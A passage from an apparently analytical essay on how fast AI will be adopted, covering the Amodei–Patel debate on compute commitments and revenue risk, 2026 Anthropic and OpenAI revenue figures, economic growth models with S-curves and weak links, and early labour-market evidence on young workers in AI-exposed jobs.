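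The first step is weak evidence of higher productivity, as Patel pointed out. Compilers, which translate engineers' code into instructions a computer can run, have long written all of those instructions without putting engineers out of work. Amodei agreed, and although AI was by then writing most of Anthropic's code, he estimated that coding models sped up the company's overall progress by only 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, described above, is much higher.

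### How a company can be right about AGI and go bankrupt

Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy as much computing power as it could if it expected AGI so soon. Amodei answered that he was much more certain about when AI would be capable than about when customers would pay for it, and that companies must reserve data centres a year or two ahead.

He worked through an example using annualised revenue, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic began 2026 at about $10 billion. Tenfold growth each year would take that to $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. To be ready for that, the company would have to sign contracts now for about $1 trillion of computing power a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. The table also lists the two other ways of being wrong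 he mentioned.

| What happens | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | None |
| Revenue falls a fifth short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Revenue grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Revenue grows tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

In the last row, the company is wrong only about the date. Its revenue reaches the $1 trillion it hoped for, but not until the end of 2028. During that year it takes in only about $390 billion and owes $1 trillion. Few lenders would cover the $610 billion gap on the promise that customers would arrive soon. The company could try to resell its spare computing power, but if customers were late across the industry, its rivals would be selling too.

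The simplified example treats computing power as the only cost and assumes the contracts can't be renegotiated. But it shows how a company can believe AGI will arrive by 2027 and still spend less than that belief suggests. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough computing power to serve strong growth but not a tenfold increase every year, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

Patel objected that a country of geniuses would not need to wait for customers. If JPMorgan refused to hire them, they could start their own companies, or the developer could set them to work on AI research. The second suggestion is close to what OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, so the extra knowledge a company would gain by spending $1 trillion a year on computing power instead of $300 billion would not justify the risk. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicts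 that each gain in research will bring the next one sooner.

Slow adoption could nevertheless push a company towards internal use without anyone choosing it. Amodei described an imaginary company that spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Half of it serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and half goes to research, so the company makes $50 billion. If customers buy only half as much, they use $25 billion of the computing power and pay $75 billion. The company then loses $25 billion but has $75 billion of computing power for research instead of $50 billion. If it survives the loss, the extra research makes its models improve faster.

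### The gamble in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has since disclosed in an amended filing that its own spending commitments total about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The payments are spread over many years, so the commitments amount to far less than $1 trillion a year. One large group of contracts runs for between one and 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

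In June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services. By then or soon after, Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, more than forty times as much. It owes much of that money however little its customers use, while many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been trying to close the gap by offering discounts to customers who commit to several years and a minimum spend.

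Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of the chips they supply, have agreed to absorb some of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion before its listing, which raised another $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic could probably survive if customers adopted its products a few quarters late, but might not if they were several years late.

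So far Anthropic seems to have made the opposite mistake and bought too little computing power in advance. Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing power, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Amodei had told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand, since customers then take computing power away from research. That assumes the company can't buy more, but Anthropic did, at a high price, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Even with that expense, buying too little is much safer than buying too much.

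### Patel's objection

Patel thinks people often blame slow adoption for what is really a weakness of the models. He calls this explanation "cope", a comforting excuse. He argues that if an AI could do an employee's job, a company should find it easier to take on the AI than to hire a person.

A new employee needs weeks to learn how a company works, whereas an AI can read all the company's messages and documents in minutes. Copies of an AI can also share what they learn. Hiring is risky too, because many of the people looking for work are people other employers did not want to keep, and interviews give only limited information about them. A company that has found a good AI can simply run more copies of it. Employers still hire people despite these difficulties, and by Patel's estimate pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages, because people are useful. If employers don't adopt AI as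 readily, the most likely explanation is that it is not yet as useful.

Patel's experience in his own business makes this hard to dismiss. He has spent years building AI tools for it. He wants them to work, and he doesn't need approval from lawyers or a security department. Many of the tasks involve only reading and writing text, which should suit a language model. He says models are about seven out of ten at picking the best clips from an interview transcript, for example. He still pays people to do it because he can't teach the model to do better. Over six months a human editor learns what he and his audience like, while the model keeps making the same sort of choices.

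He suspects that programming is a misleading guide to other jobs. A program's code records much of what a new engineer needs to know, so a model can read it and start work. In most other jobs, nobody has written such knowledge down. A claims handler may know which garages inflate their estimates, though no document says so.

Patel also asked where the new software was if programmers had become so productive. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but were about 20% slower. That evidence was already getting old when he cited it, and METR's later study, described above, found a small speed-up. But his question was still fair in February, and a company can't answer it by being enthusiastic about its own tools.

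### Amodei's reply

Amodei argued that a tool's abilities can't explain why one company adopts it many months before another whose developers do similar work. He did not claim that AGI already existed and was held back only by paperwork. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", he said, and if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know.

Amodei thought models would soon overcome the weakness Patel described. A model can already read around a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and it learns from what it reads while working on a task. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, in which a model keeps what it learns on the job, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He did not think the company needed continual learning to earn trillions of dollars.

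On computer use, he in effect agreed with Patel that the models' limited capabilities were slowing adoption. Asked about video editing, he said that models would need to become much more reliable at using a computer, and that this was "actually blocking deployment". Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year.

The two arguments mostly concern different comparisons, and both can be right. Amodei compares a large company with a start-up, and paperwork explains why the large company is behind. Patel compares an AI with an employee, and the AI's inability to learn the job explains why even he keeps his editors. Patel's comparison is more relevant to when AI will take over whole jobs, but it leaves out the need to control access to files. Sensible companies don't give a new employee all their files on the first day, and a security department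 should take time to decide whether to let an AI read them all.

### Telling the two explanations apart

New companies offer the best test. An insurer founded next year by people keen to use AI would have no old software or existing staff, but it would face the same regulator as established insurers, so regulation couldn't explain any difference between them. If it settles similar claims just as well with a tenth of the handlers, then AI can do most of the job and established insurers are slow to use it. If it hires about as many handlers per claim as they do, AI can't yet do the job. By this test, Patel's small business supports his own explanation, though one podcast is a small sample.

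The timing of use also helps show what holds customers back. If it is approval and training, their use of a model should keep climbing for many months after its release, and a better model should make little difference at first. If it is the models' abilities, use should jump within weeks of a better model's release. Prices complicate this, since a cheaper model can have the same effect as a better one.

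OpenAI's recent results fit the second pattern better. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to competitive new models, lower prices and AI agents that automate customers' work. Customers who had already approved OpenAI's products apparently increased their spending within a few months. The results are weaker evidence about the companies Amodei had in mind, which had yet to approve any of those products.

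### How fast revenue has grown

Spending on AI is still growing very quickly, though less evenly than Amodei's smooth curve suggests.

| Company | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth from Q2 to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 47% |
| OpenAI | about $3.8 billion | about $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | nearly 50% |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing and OpenAI's from people familiar with its accounts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) that the two companies' totals are not directly comparable. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some cloud sales of its models. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI but affects the growth rates less.

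In February, Amodei expected Anthropic's growth to slow this year, but at first it sped up. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought annualised revenue to about $26 billion by the end of May, but it reached $47 billion that month, according to Fortune (2026). Revenue growth then slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would grow 4.7 times in a year, just below the fivefold growth at which, in Amodei's example, a company that had planned for tenfold growth goes bankrupt.

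OpenAI's figures show how hard the planning is. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue had not grown in two months and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. OpenAI missed by this much within months, a similar margin to that of the imaginary company in Amodei's example, which expected $1 trillion and earned $800 billion but had to forecast nearly two years ahead.

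A slowdown at one company does not necessarily mean that customers are adopting AI more slowly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter to a strong competing model from OpenAI, several Claude models that users disliked, data retention problems with Claude Fable, and possibly a seasonal dip. Most of these are reasons to choose another supplier, but data retention is the kind of problem a customer's compliance department would raise however capable it thought the model was.

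Revenue tracks how heavily customers use AI more closely than it would in most industries, because so many customers pay by the amount they use. Usage-based fees from businesses made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, by Kahn's figures. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, Nolan reports. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, so use probably grew somewhat faster than reported revenue. At OpenAI, business revenue doubled in the quarter and now makes up about half the total. Businesses therefore accounted for roughly $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase, and consumers for the rest.

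These sums are still small compared with the value of the work AI might one day do. The two companies' third-quarter revenue comes to $108 billion a year, about 0.2% of Patel's $50 trillion figure for human wages. But if AI does each task for a tenth of what a person would cost, that $108 billion buys work worth about 2% of all wages. The calculation leaves out Google and every other developer, and it includes some spending on things nobody would have paid a person to do.

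Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to see how AI could fail to bring in trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. If the two companies' combined revenue kept growing at its third-quarter pace, it would reach $2 trillion a year in mid-2028. If revenue took twice as long to double, it would reach that level in the spring of 2030, narrowly missing his date. His prediction no longer requires growth to speed up, though one good quarter is weak evidence that growth will continue, as OpenAI's two flat months show.

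### Access, occasional use and reorganisation

Revenue does not measure what share of firms or workers use AI, and even a survey that did could mislead. Imagine an insurer that buys an AI assistant for all 1,000 of its claims handlers. In a given month, 600 of them try it and 100 use it every day, but the department settles claims exactly as it did before. A headline could give the rate of adoption as 100%, 60%, 10% or zero, depending on whether adoption means having access, using AI at all, using it daily or changing how the work is done.

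The published figures best measure access and the amount of use. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, so access is widespread. Usage fees show that some customers use AI heavily, but not how many. A few thousand programmers who run AI agents all day can bring in more money than a million people who ask a chatbot for recipes, so revenue can grow rapidly even if most workers hardly use AI.

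There is less evidence that companies have reorganised around AI. A company that had rebuilt its claims department around Claude would want guaranteed access next year at a known price, and might sign a long contract to get it. The $10.8 billion that Anthropic's customers had contracted for in June was less than its revenue in the second quarter alone, so most of them had not committed themselves for long. But they may have wanted to be free to switch to a better model, and a company can depend heavily on AI without depending on one supplier. A rise in long contracts over the next year would be a better sign of reorganisation than another quarter of growing revenue.

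The same distinctions matter in judging Amodei's claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. A personal computer in the 1980s was expensive, so someone who bought one had usually decided to use it. Trying a free chatbot once is more like borrowing a friend's computer for an afternoon. A fair comparison would match households that bought a computer, or paid for an internet connection in the 1990s, with people who pay for AI, and office workers who had a computer on their desks with people who use AI in their daily work. The starting dates should match too. Counting AI from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 leaves out the years when only specialists used language models, so the count for personal computers should leave out the hobbyists' kits of the 1970s and begin with the machines sold to offices.

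Even on these stricter terms, 100 million paying users at a single company in four years is a very fast start. But people could use AI through the computers and internet connections they already had, so its early speed is mainly good evidence that access will not be the bottleneck. It is much weaker evidence that reorganisation will be quick. Computers did not make reorganisation quick either, and it brought most of the gains from electric motors.

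## How the date of AGI and the speed of adoption combine in economic models

A five-year delay in AGI makes a large difference to the economy of 2035 if companies can reorganise within a few years, but much less if they need a generation. Economic models can give rough estimates of this effect, but most were built to predict growth and either treat adoption crudely or leave it out.

### A five-year delay on an S-curve

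New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the most reluctant users remain. The standard formula for such an S-curve is:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, m is the year in which that share reaches half, and k sets the speed of adoption. Suppose adoption is 10% in the year AGI arrives, because some firms have already reorganised around weaker AI, and then takes T years to reach 90%. Then k = 4.394/T, and m is T/2 years after AGI arrives.

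| Years from 10% to 90% (T) | Adoption in 2035 if AGI arrives in 2027 | Adoption in 2035 if AGI arrives in 2032 | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 61% | 38 points |
| 10 | 79% | 29% | 50 points |
| 25 | 31% | 16% | 15 points |

A five-year delay in AGI lowers adoption in 2035 by 38 percentage points when adoption is fast and by 15 when it is slow. The reduction is largest at the intermediate speed, because 2035 then falls on the steep part of the adoption curve. The effect also depends on the year in which adoption is measured. By 2045, an economy that adopts AGI in five years has almost finished adopting it whether it came in 2027 or 2032, while one that takes 25 years has reached 72% if AGI came in 2027 and 52% if it came in 2032. At every speed, the delay makes each level of adoption arrive exactly five years later.

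The speed of adoption can easily matter more than the date of AGI. If one economy gets AGI in 2027 and takes 25 years to adopt it, and another gets it in 2032 and takes five, the second overtakes the first in adoption by early 2033, little more than a year after it gets AGI. Workers would also notice the difference in pace, because adoption rises by up to 22 percentage points a year on the five-year curve and up to about 4 on the 25-year curve.

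The example probably overstates the loss from a delay. If AGI arrived in 2032, firms would have had five more years to get used to weaker AI, so adoption might start well above 10%.

### Whether better AI shortens adoption

The calculation treats T as fixed, but the three views differ on how much AI progress would shorten it. Kapoor and Narayanan think T depends mostly on organisations, laws and habits, which better models do little to change. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence shortens T drastically. Amodei expects better products to shorten it, but only to the months or few years that large companies need for approvals and training.

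Now suppose adoption starts at the 25-year pace when AGI arrives, but speeds up to the five-year pace three years later because AI has improved. If AGI arrives in 2027, adoption reaches 94% in 2035, compared with 31% without the speedup. If AGI arrives in 2032, adoption speeds up only in 2035, when it is still at 16%. The five-year delay therefore lowers adoption in 2035 by 78 percentage points, about twice as much as when adoption is fast throughout. The date of AGI matters most to people who expect AI to improve quickly after AGI and to remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

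*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop where about 50 staff and outside experts discussed two five-year scenarios. Both assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, and they differed only in how fast it spread. Participants expected AI to raise output in both scenarios, with larger gains and widespread job losses if it spread quickly. They expected industries to diverge if it spread slowly, because tighter rules and stronger resistance would hold some of them back. The workshop was a structured discussion and produced no growth figures. Because the scenarios fixed the speed of diffusion in advance, they also can't show whether better AI would change that speed.

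### From adoption to output

An adoption rate does not show how much more an economy produces. To work that out, economists often use task-based models, which treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reading an accident report or repairing a car, that people or machines can do. The simplest version multiplies two numbers:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

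Making a task cheaper raises productivity in proportion to the task's share of the economy's costs. If AI affects tasks that account for 5% of costs and makes them 13% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.65%. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, based on the estimates then available of which tasks it could affect and how much it saved.

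That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes the AI of early 2024. It was also sensitive to its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain more than ten times as large, at 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Later estimates from economists at the OECD and the European Central Bank fall in between, at 0.25 to 0.6 points, according to the table in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025).

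The formula is still useful for combining the date of AGI with the speed of adoption. Suppose AGI could halve the cost of tasks that make up 40% of the economy, so that full adoption would raise productivity by 20%. Multiplying by the adoption rates above gives the gain by 2035:

- 20% if AGI arrives in 2027 and adoption takes five years
- 12% if it arrives in 2032 and adoption takes five years
- 6% if it arrives in 2027 and adoption takes 25 years
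- 3% if it arrives in 2032 and adoption takes 25 years

The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it is already less accurate for a gain of 20%. It also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which people who expect AGI to transform the economy think will produce most of the gains.

### Wages when automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that wages can fall even while output rises if automation moves faster than the economy can build machines, including the chips that run AI.

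In a simplified example, an economy needs equal amounts of 100 tasks and has 100 workers and 100 machines, all working at the same speed. If machines can do only 30 of the tasks, there are plenty of machines, and output depends on how fast the workers do the other 70. Workers are scarce, so they earn good wages. If machines can do 80, there are too few machines, so some workers have to do tasks that machines could also do. Nobody will pay them more than a machine would cost for the same work.

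Workers become scarce again only if the number of machines rises above 400, because the 80 automated tasks need four times as much work as the remaining 20. With 90 automated tasks the threshold is 900, and with 99 it is 9,900. If the number of machines grows by 5% a year, it takes 28 years to quadruple. It would have to grow by 32% a year to quadruple within five years. Investment therefore has time to keep up if adoption is slow, but might not if adoption is fast.

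In Korinek and Suh's simulation of their baseline AGI scenario, the tasks that machines cannot do disappear over 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete, and the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. In a more aggressive scenario, the process takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In another, a burst of automation makes wages collapse early, but automation then slows down and capital catches up. Wages start growing again because people still have tasks that machines cannot do.

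In these scenarios, the 20 and 5 years combine the time AI takes to learn tasks and the time employers take to let it do them. If AGI comes five years later and everything else stays the same, the wage collapse also comes five years later. Slower adoption can do more than postpone the collapse, because it gives the economy time to build up capital while people still do some tasks that AI does not.

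### Weak links

Suppose the insurer's AI settles a claim for a damaged car in a minute instead of a week. The customer still waits three weeks for the garage to repair it. Settling the claim in a second would make no difference to her, because the repair now accounts for nearly all the delay. Economists call tasks like the repair weak links, and these tasks can keep growth modest even after everyone has adopted AI.

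How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. Suppose an economy spends half its money on tasks that AI does, and AI's productivity at them doubles every year. It spends the other half on tasks that people do, and their productivity grows by 0.5% a year. If the elasticity is 0.5 and people and equipment don't move between tasks, output is 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b), where a is AI's productivity and b is people's.

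| Year | AI's productivity | People's productivity | Output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.005 | 1.34 | 34% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.010 | 1.61 | 21% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.015 | 1.80 | 12% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.025 | 1.99 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.051 | 2.10 | 0.6% |

After ten years AI is a thousand times as productive as at the start, but output has only doubled, and growth has fallen almost to the 0.5% a year at which people become more productive. The speed of adoption determines how long that doubling takes. If it takes five years, output grows by about 15% a year from the doubling, which would feel like a revolution, while over 25 years the gain is a little under 3% a year, which would feel like a long boom.

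Computers are the main historical example. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, AI might only continue the trend. Jones calls this a pessimistic possibility and thinks AI will change the world much more than the internet did, though over perhaps 30 years instead of five.

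Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at part of the economy. If that part accounts for a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by only about 2%. The modelers put cognitive work at about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by 19% with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, by 50% with 0.5, and by 238% with 0.75. Universally adopted AGI might therefore raise output by a fifth or more than triple it, depending on an elasticity that economists can estimate only from past technologies.

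The formula also holds everything else fixed, so it assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work do not move to other jobs. If they and their equipment do move, and are as productive in the remaining tasks as the people and equipment already there, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ) and the gain rises from 19% to 78%. An accountant would need time to become a good electrician, so the actual gain is probably between the two figures, and nearer 19% in the first years.

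Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as automation helps researchers find new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the historical pace of American business as a whole, and in another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Historical pace | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
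| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy, but it does show that if machines eventually do everything, weak links delay very fast growth without preventing it. The delay can be long. At the historical pace, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or leave 3% to people permanently.

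These results are preliminary. In Jones's slides from May, five weeks after the paper, growth in the faster version reaches 13% by 2040. The simulations also rely on uncertain estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti got these by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each was automated in past years, an approach they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines in American business might have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers, instead of 3.6.

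### Why GATE predicts much faster growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) presents a model that also has weak links but usually predicts a huge acceleration. In the model, society invests in chips and better algorithms. More computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more for running it provides more "digital workers" to do them. The extra output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the benefit households get from consumption over time.

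Growth can become so fast because society can build more digital workers. Ordinarily, saving adds machines but not people. If labour accounts for 60% of production, doubling the machines raises output by about 32%, and each further doubling takes more investment relative to the output it adds. If machines can also do the work of people, society can double both machines and workers, which doubles output.

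*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that, in the default version of its model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50–70%. The paper then added three assumptions that slow growth: smaller returns to AI research, investors who are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

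There is little reason to trust the dates in GATE. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The optimal AI investment for 2025 in that run is $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative picture. That picture is still informative, because weak links slowed growth in the model less than Potlogea and Ho had expected.

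GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's. The table applies the formulas above to a case where productivity becomes infinite in a third of the economy. The last column is closer to how both models treat workers, since GATE's default version and Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers move freely to the tasks that machines can't yet do.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if workers stay where they are | Gain if workers move freely |
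|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 19% | 78% |
| 0.6 (GATE) | 87% | 180% |

Even a 180% gain happens only once, so it could produce several years of very fast growth but not lasting growth. For growth to stay that fast, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks until none of them holds the economy back. The key difference between the models is how soon this happens. In GATE, AI can do any task once it has enough computing power, and Epoch AI's documentation describes no separate treatment of physical work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people keep some essential tasks for decades, even in the faster version. When Jones and Tonetti let machines take over every task, their model also produces explosive growth.

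*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Some critics of Jones and Tonetti accept weak links but expect them to disappear sooner. For instance, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. This criticism is reasonable for cognitive work. In the faster simulation, machines initially take over 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, and at that rate half of the tasks would still be left after 17 years. If AGI could do nearly all cognitive work and firms adopted it within five years, automation would be much faster. But AGI would not by itself repair cars or care for the elderly, so AGI in 2027 would not meet GATE's condition for explosive growth until robots could do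 most physical work too.

The models also treat adoption differently, though neither has an S-curve and companies in both switch to machines as soon as it pays. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the historical record, in which companies often took years to buy machines that already existed. Their results therefore include past delays in adoption, which appear as slow progress in the machines themselves. GATE bases the pace on computing power, so it has no such delays, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that it leaves out diffusion. Jones and Tonetti's dates are thus the better guide if AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies, but they are too late if AI can install itself.

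Neither model is much use for studying a company that keeps AGI to itself. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on the model of the same name, lists among the model's limitations that a single planner makes all the decisions, so no company can withhold an AI model or rush it out to beat a rival. AI in GATE also cannot speed up research outside computing, which would be one of the main benefits of keeping an automated researcher in-house.

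### The productivity J-curve

Even when adoption is going well, AI may at first look useless or harmful in productivity statistics. At the insurer, experienced claims handlers spend months writing down how they make decisions, checking the AI's drafts and learning new jobs, and they settle fewer claims in the meantime. The new procedures and retrained staff are valuable, but national statistics mostly do not count them as output. Measured productivity therefore falls or grows more slowly, then rises later when the new arrangements start to increase output. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. It would also fit the early days of electric factories, when owners were still learning how to lay them out.

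The S-curve from the start of this section shows how the dip depends on the speed of adoption. Suppose reorganising one worker's job takes six months of somebody's time and then raises that worker's output by 30%. The table compares measured productivity with its level before any firm adopted AI.

| Years after AGI | Adoption takes 5 years | Adoption takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1% | +2.2% |
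| 1 | −1.4% | +2.6% |
| 2 | +0.1% | +3.0% |
| 3 | +5.9% | +3.5% |
| 5 | +22.0% | +4.8% |

For the first two years after AGI, the economy that adopts AI quickly has worse productivity figures than the one that adopts it slowly. At the two-year mark, more than a tenth of its workforce is reorganising, compared with about 1% in the slow economy. It pulls ahead only in the third year. Weak productivity figures in 2028 or 2029 would therefore be poor evidence that firms were slow to adopt an AGI built in 2027.

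The dip depends on how much time reorganising takes. If it takes four months per job instead of six, measured productivity never falls below its starting level, although it still grows slowly at first. AI could reduce that time by doing some of the reorganising. But the table assumes that each job becomes 30% more productive as soon as it is reorganised. If staff then need another year to get used to the new arrangements, the dip is deeper and lasts longer.

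## What labour markets show so far

The evidence so far does not fit neatly with the idea that AI changes jobs as soon as it can do the work, which would mean employment is now falling in every occupation whose tasks AI can do. Nor does it fit neatly with the idea that nothing happens until firms adopt AI, which would mean employment is falling only at the firms that use it. This is partly because economists can estimate what AI could do in an occupation much more easily than they can find out which employers use it.

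### Theoretical and observed exposure

An occupation's theoretical exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do, and its observed exposure is the share for which people already use AI. Economists calculate both from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 produced one widely used measure of theoretical exposure by rating how much of each task a language model could do. Anthropic measures observed exposure by matching conversations with its model Claude to the same tasks.

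The use of AI at work can fall far short of what it is capable of. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, Anthropic found that language models could speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but that their use affected only 33%. Slow adoption probably explains much of this gap. But speeding up a task is a lower standard than doing it without human help, so the 94% overstates how much work employers could hand over to AI. The 33% probably understates use, because it counts only Claude and many programmers use other companies' models.

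Most studies rank occupations by theoretical exposure to AI, so they mainly test whether jobs change where AI could do the work. Testing the effect of adoption requires much rarer data on how particular workers or firms use AI.

### The labour market as a whole

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment still fell, to 4.0% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The government lowered its figures for the previous two months by a total of 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The monthly figures below come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the official data.

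| Month in 2026 | Jobs added, as reported in early November | Jobs added, latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| September | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| October | 165,000 | 144,000 |
| November | – | −6,000 |

Employers added a weak average of 47,000 jobs a month over the three months, and hourly pay was 3.0% higher than a year earlier. Little of this points to AI in particular. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the November loss with high interest rates and inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) lists professional and business services, which include many office jobs exposed to AI, among the sectors that grew in October.

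The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for larger and slower changes. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, which its researchers published with Brookings, covers the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The mix of American occupations changed slightly faster in that period than it had when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT existed. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

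The Budget Lab looks for any large change, whatever its cause, and does not try to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates or the end of the pandemic. Its researchers accept that their method would miss a small effect. For example, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the payroll data described below, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations when ChatGPT came out. If employment among these exposed young workers fell 21 percentage points behind, the shortfall would be at most about 1.2% of all jobs. That could badly damage the prospects of new graduates while hardly changing the national mix of occupations.

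### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data from ADP, a company that pays wages on behalf of other firms. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into fifths by theoretical exposure.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
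|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| All workers | about +6% |

Employment of young workers in the more exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of other young workers since 2022. For every 100 employed in 2022, there are now 89 rather than 110. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

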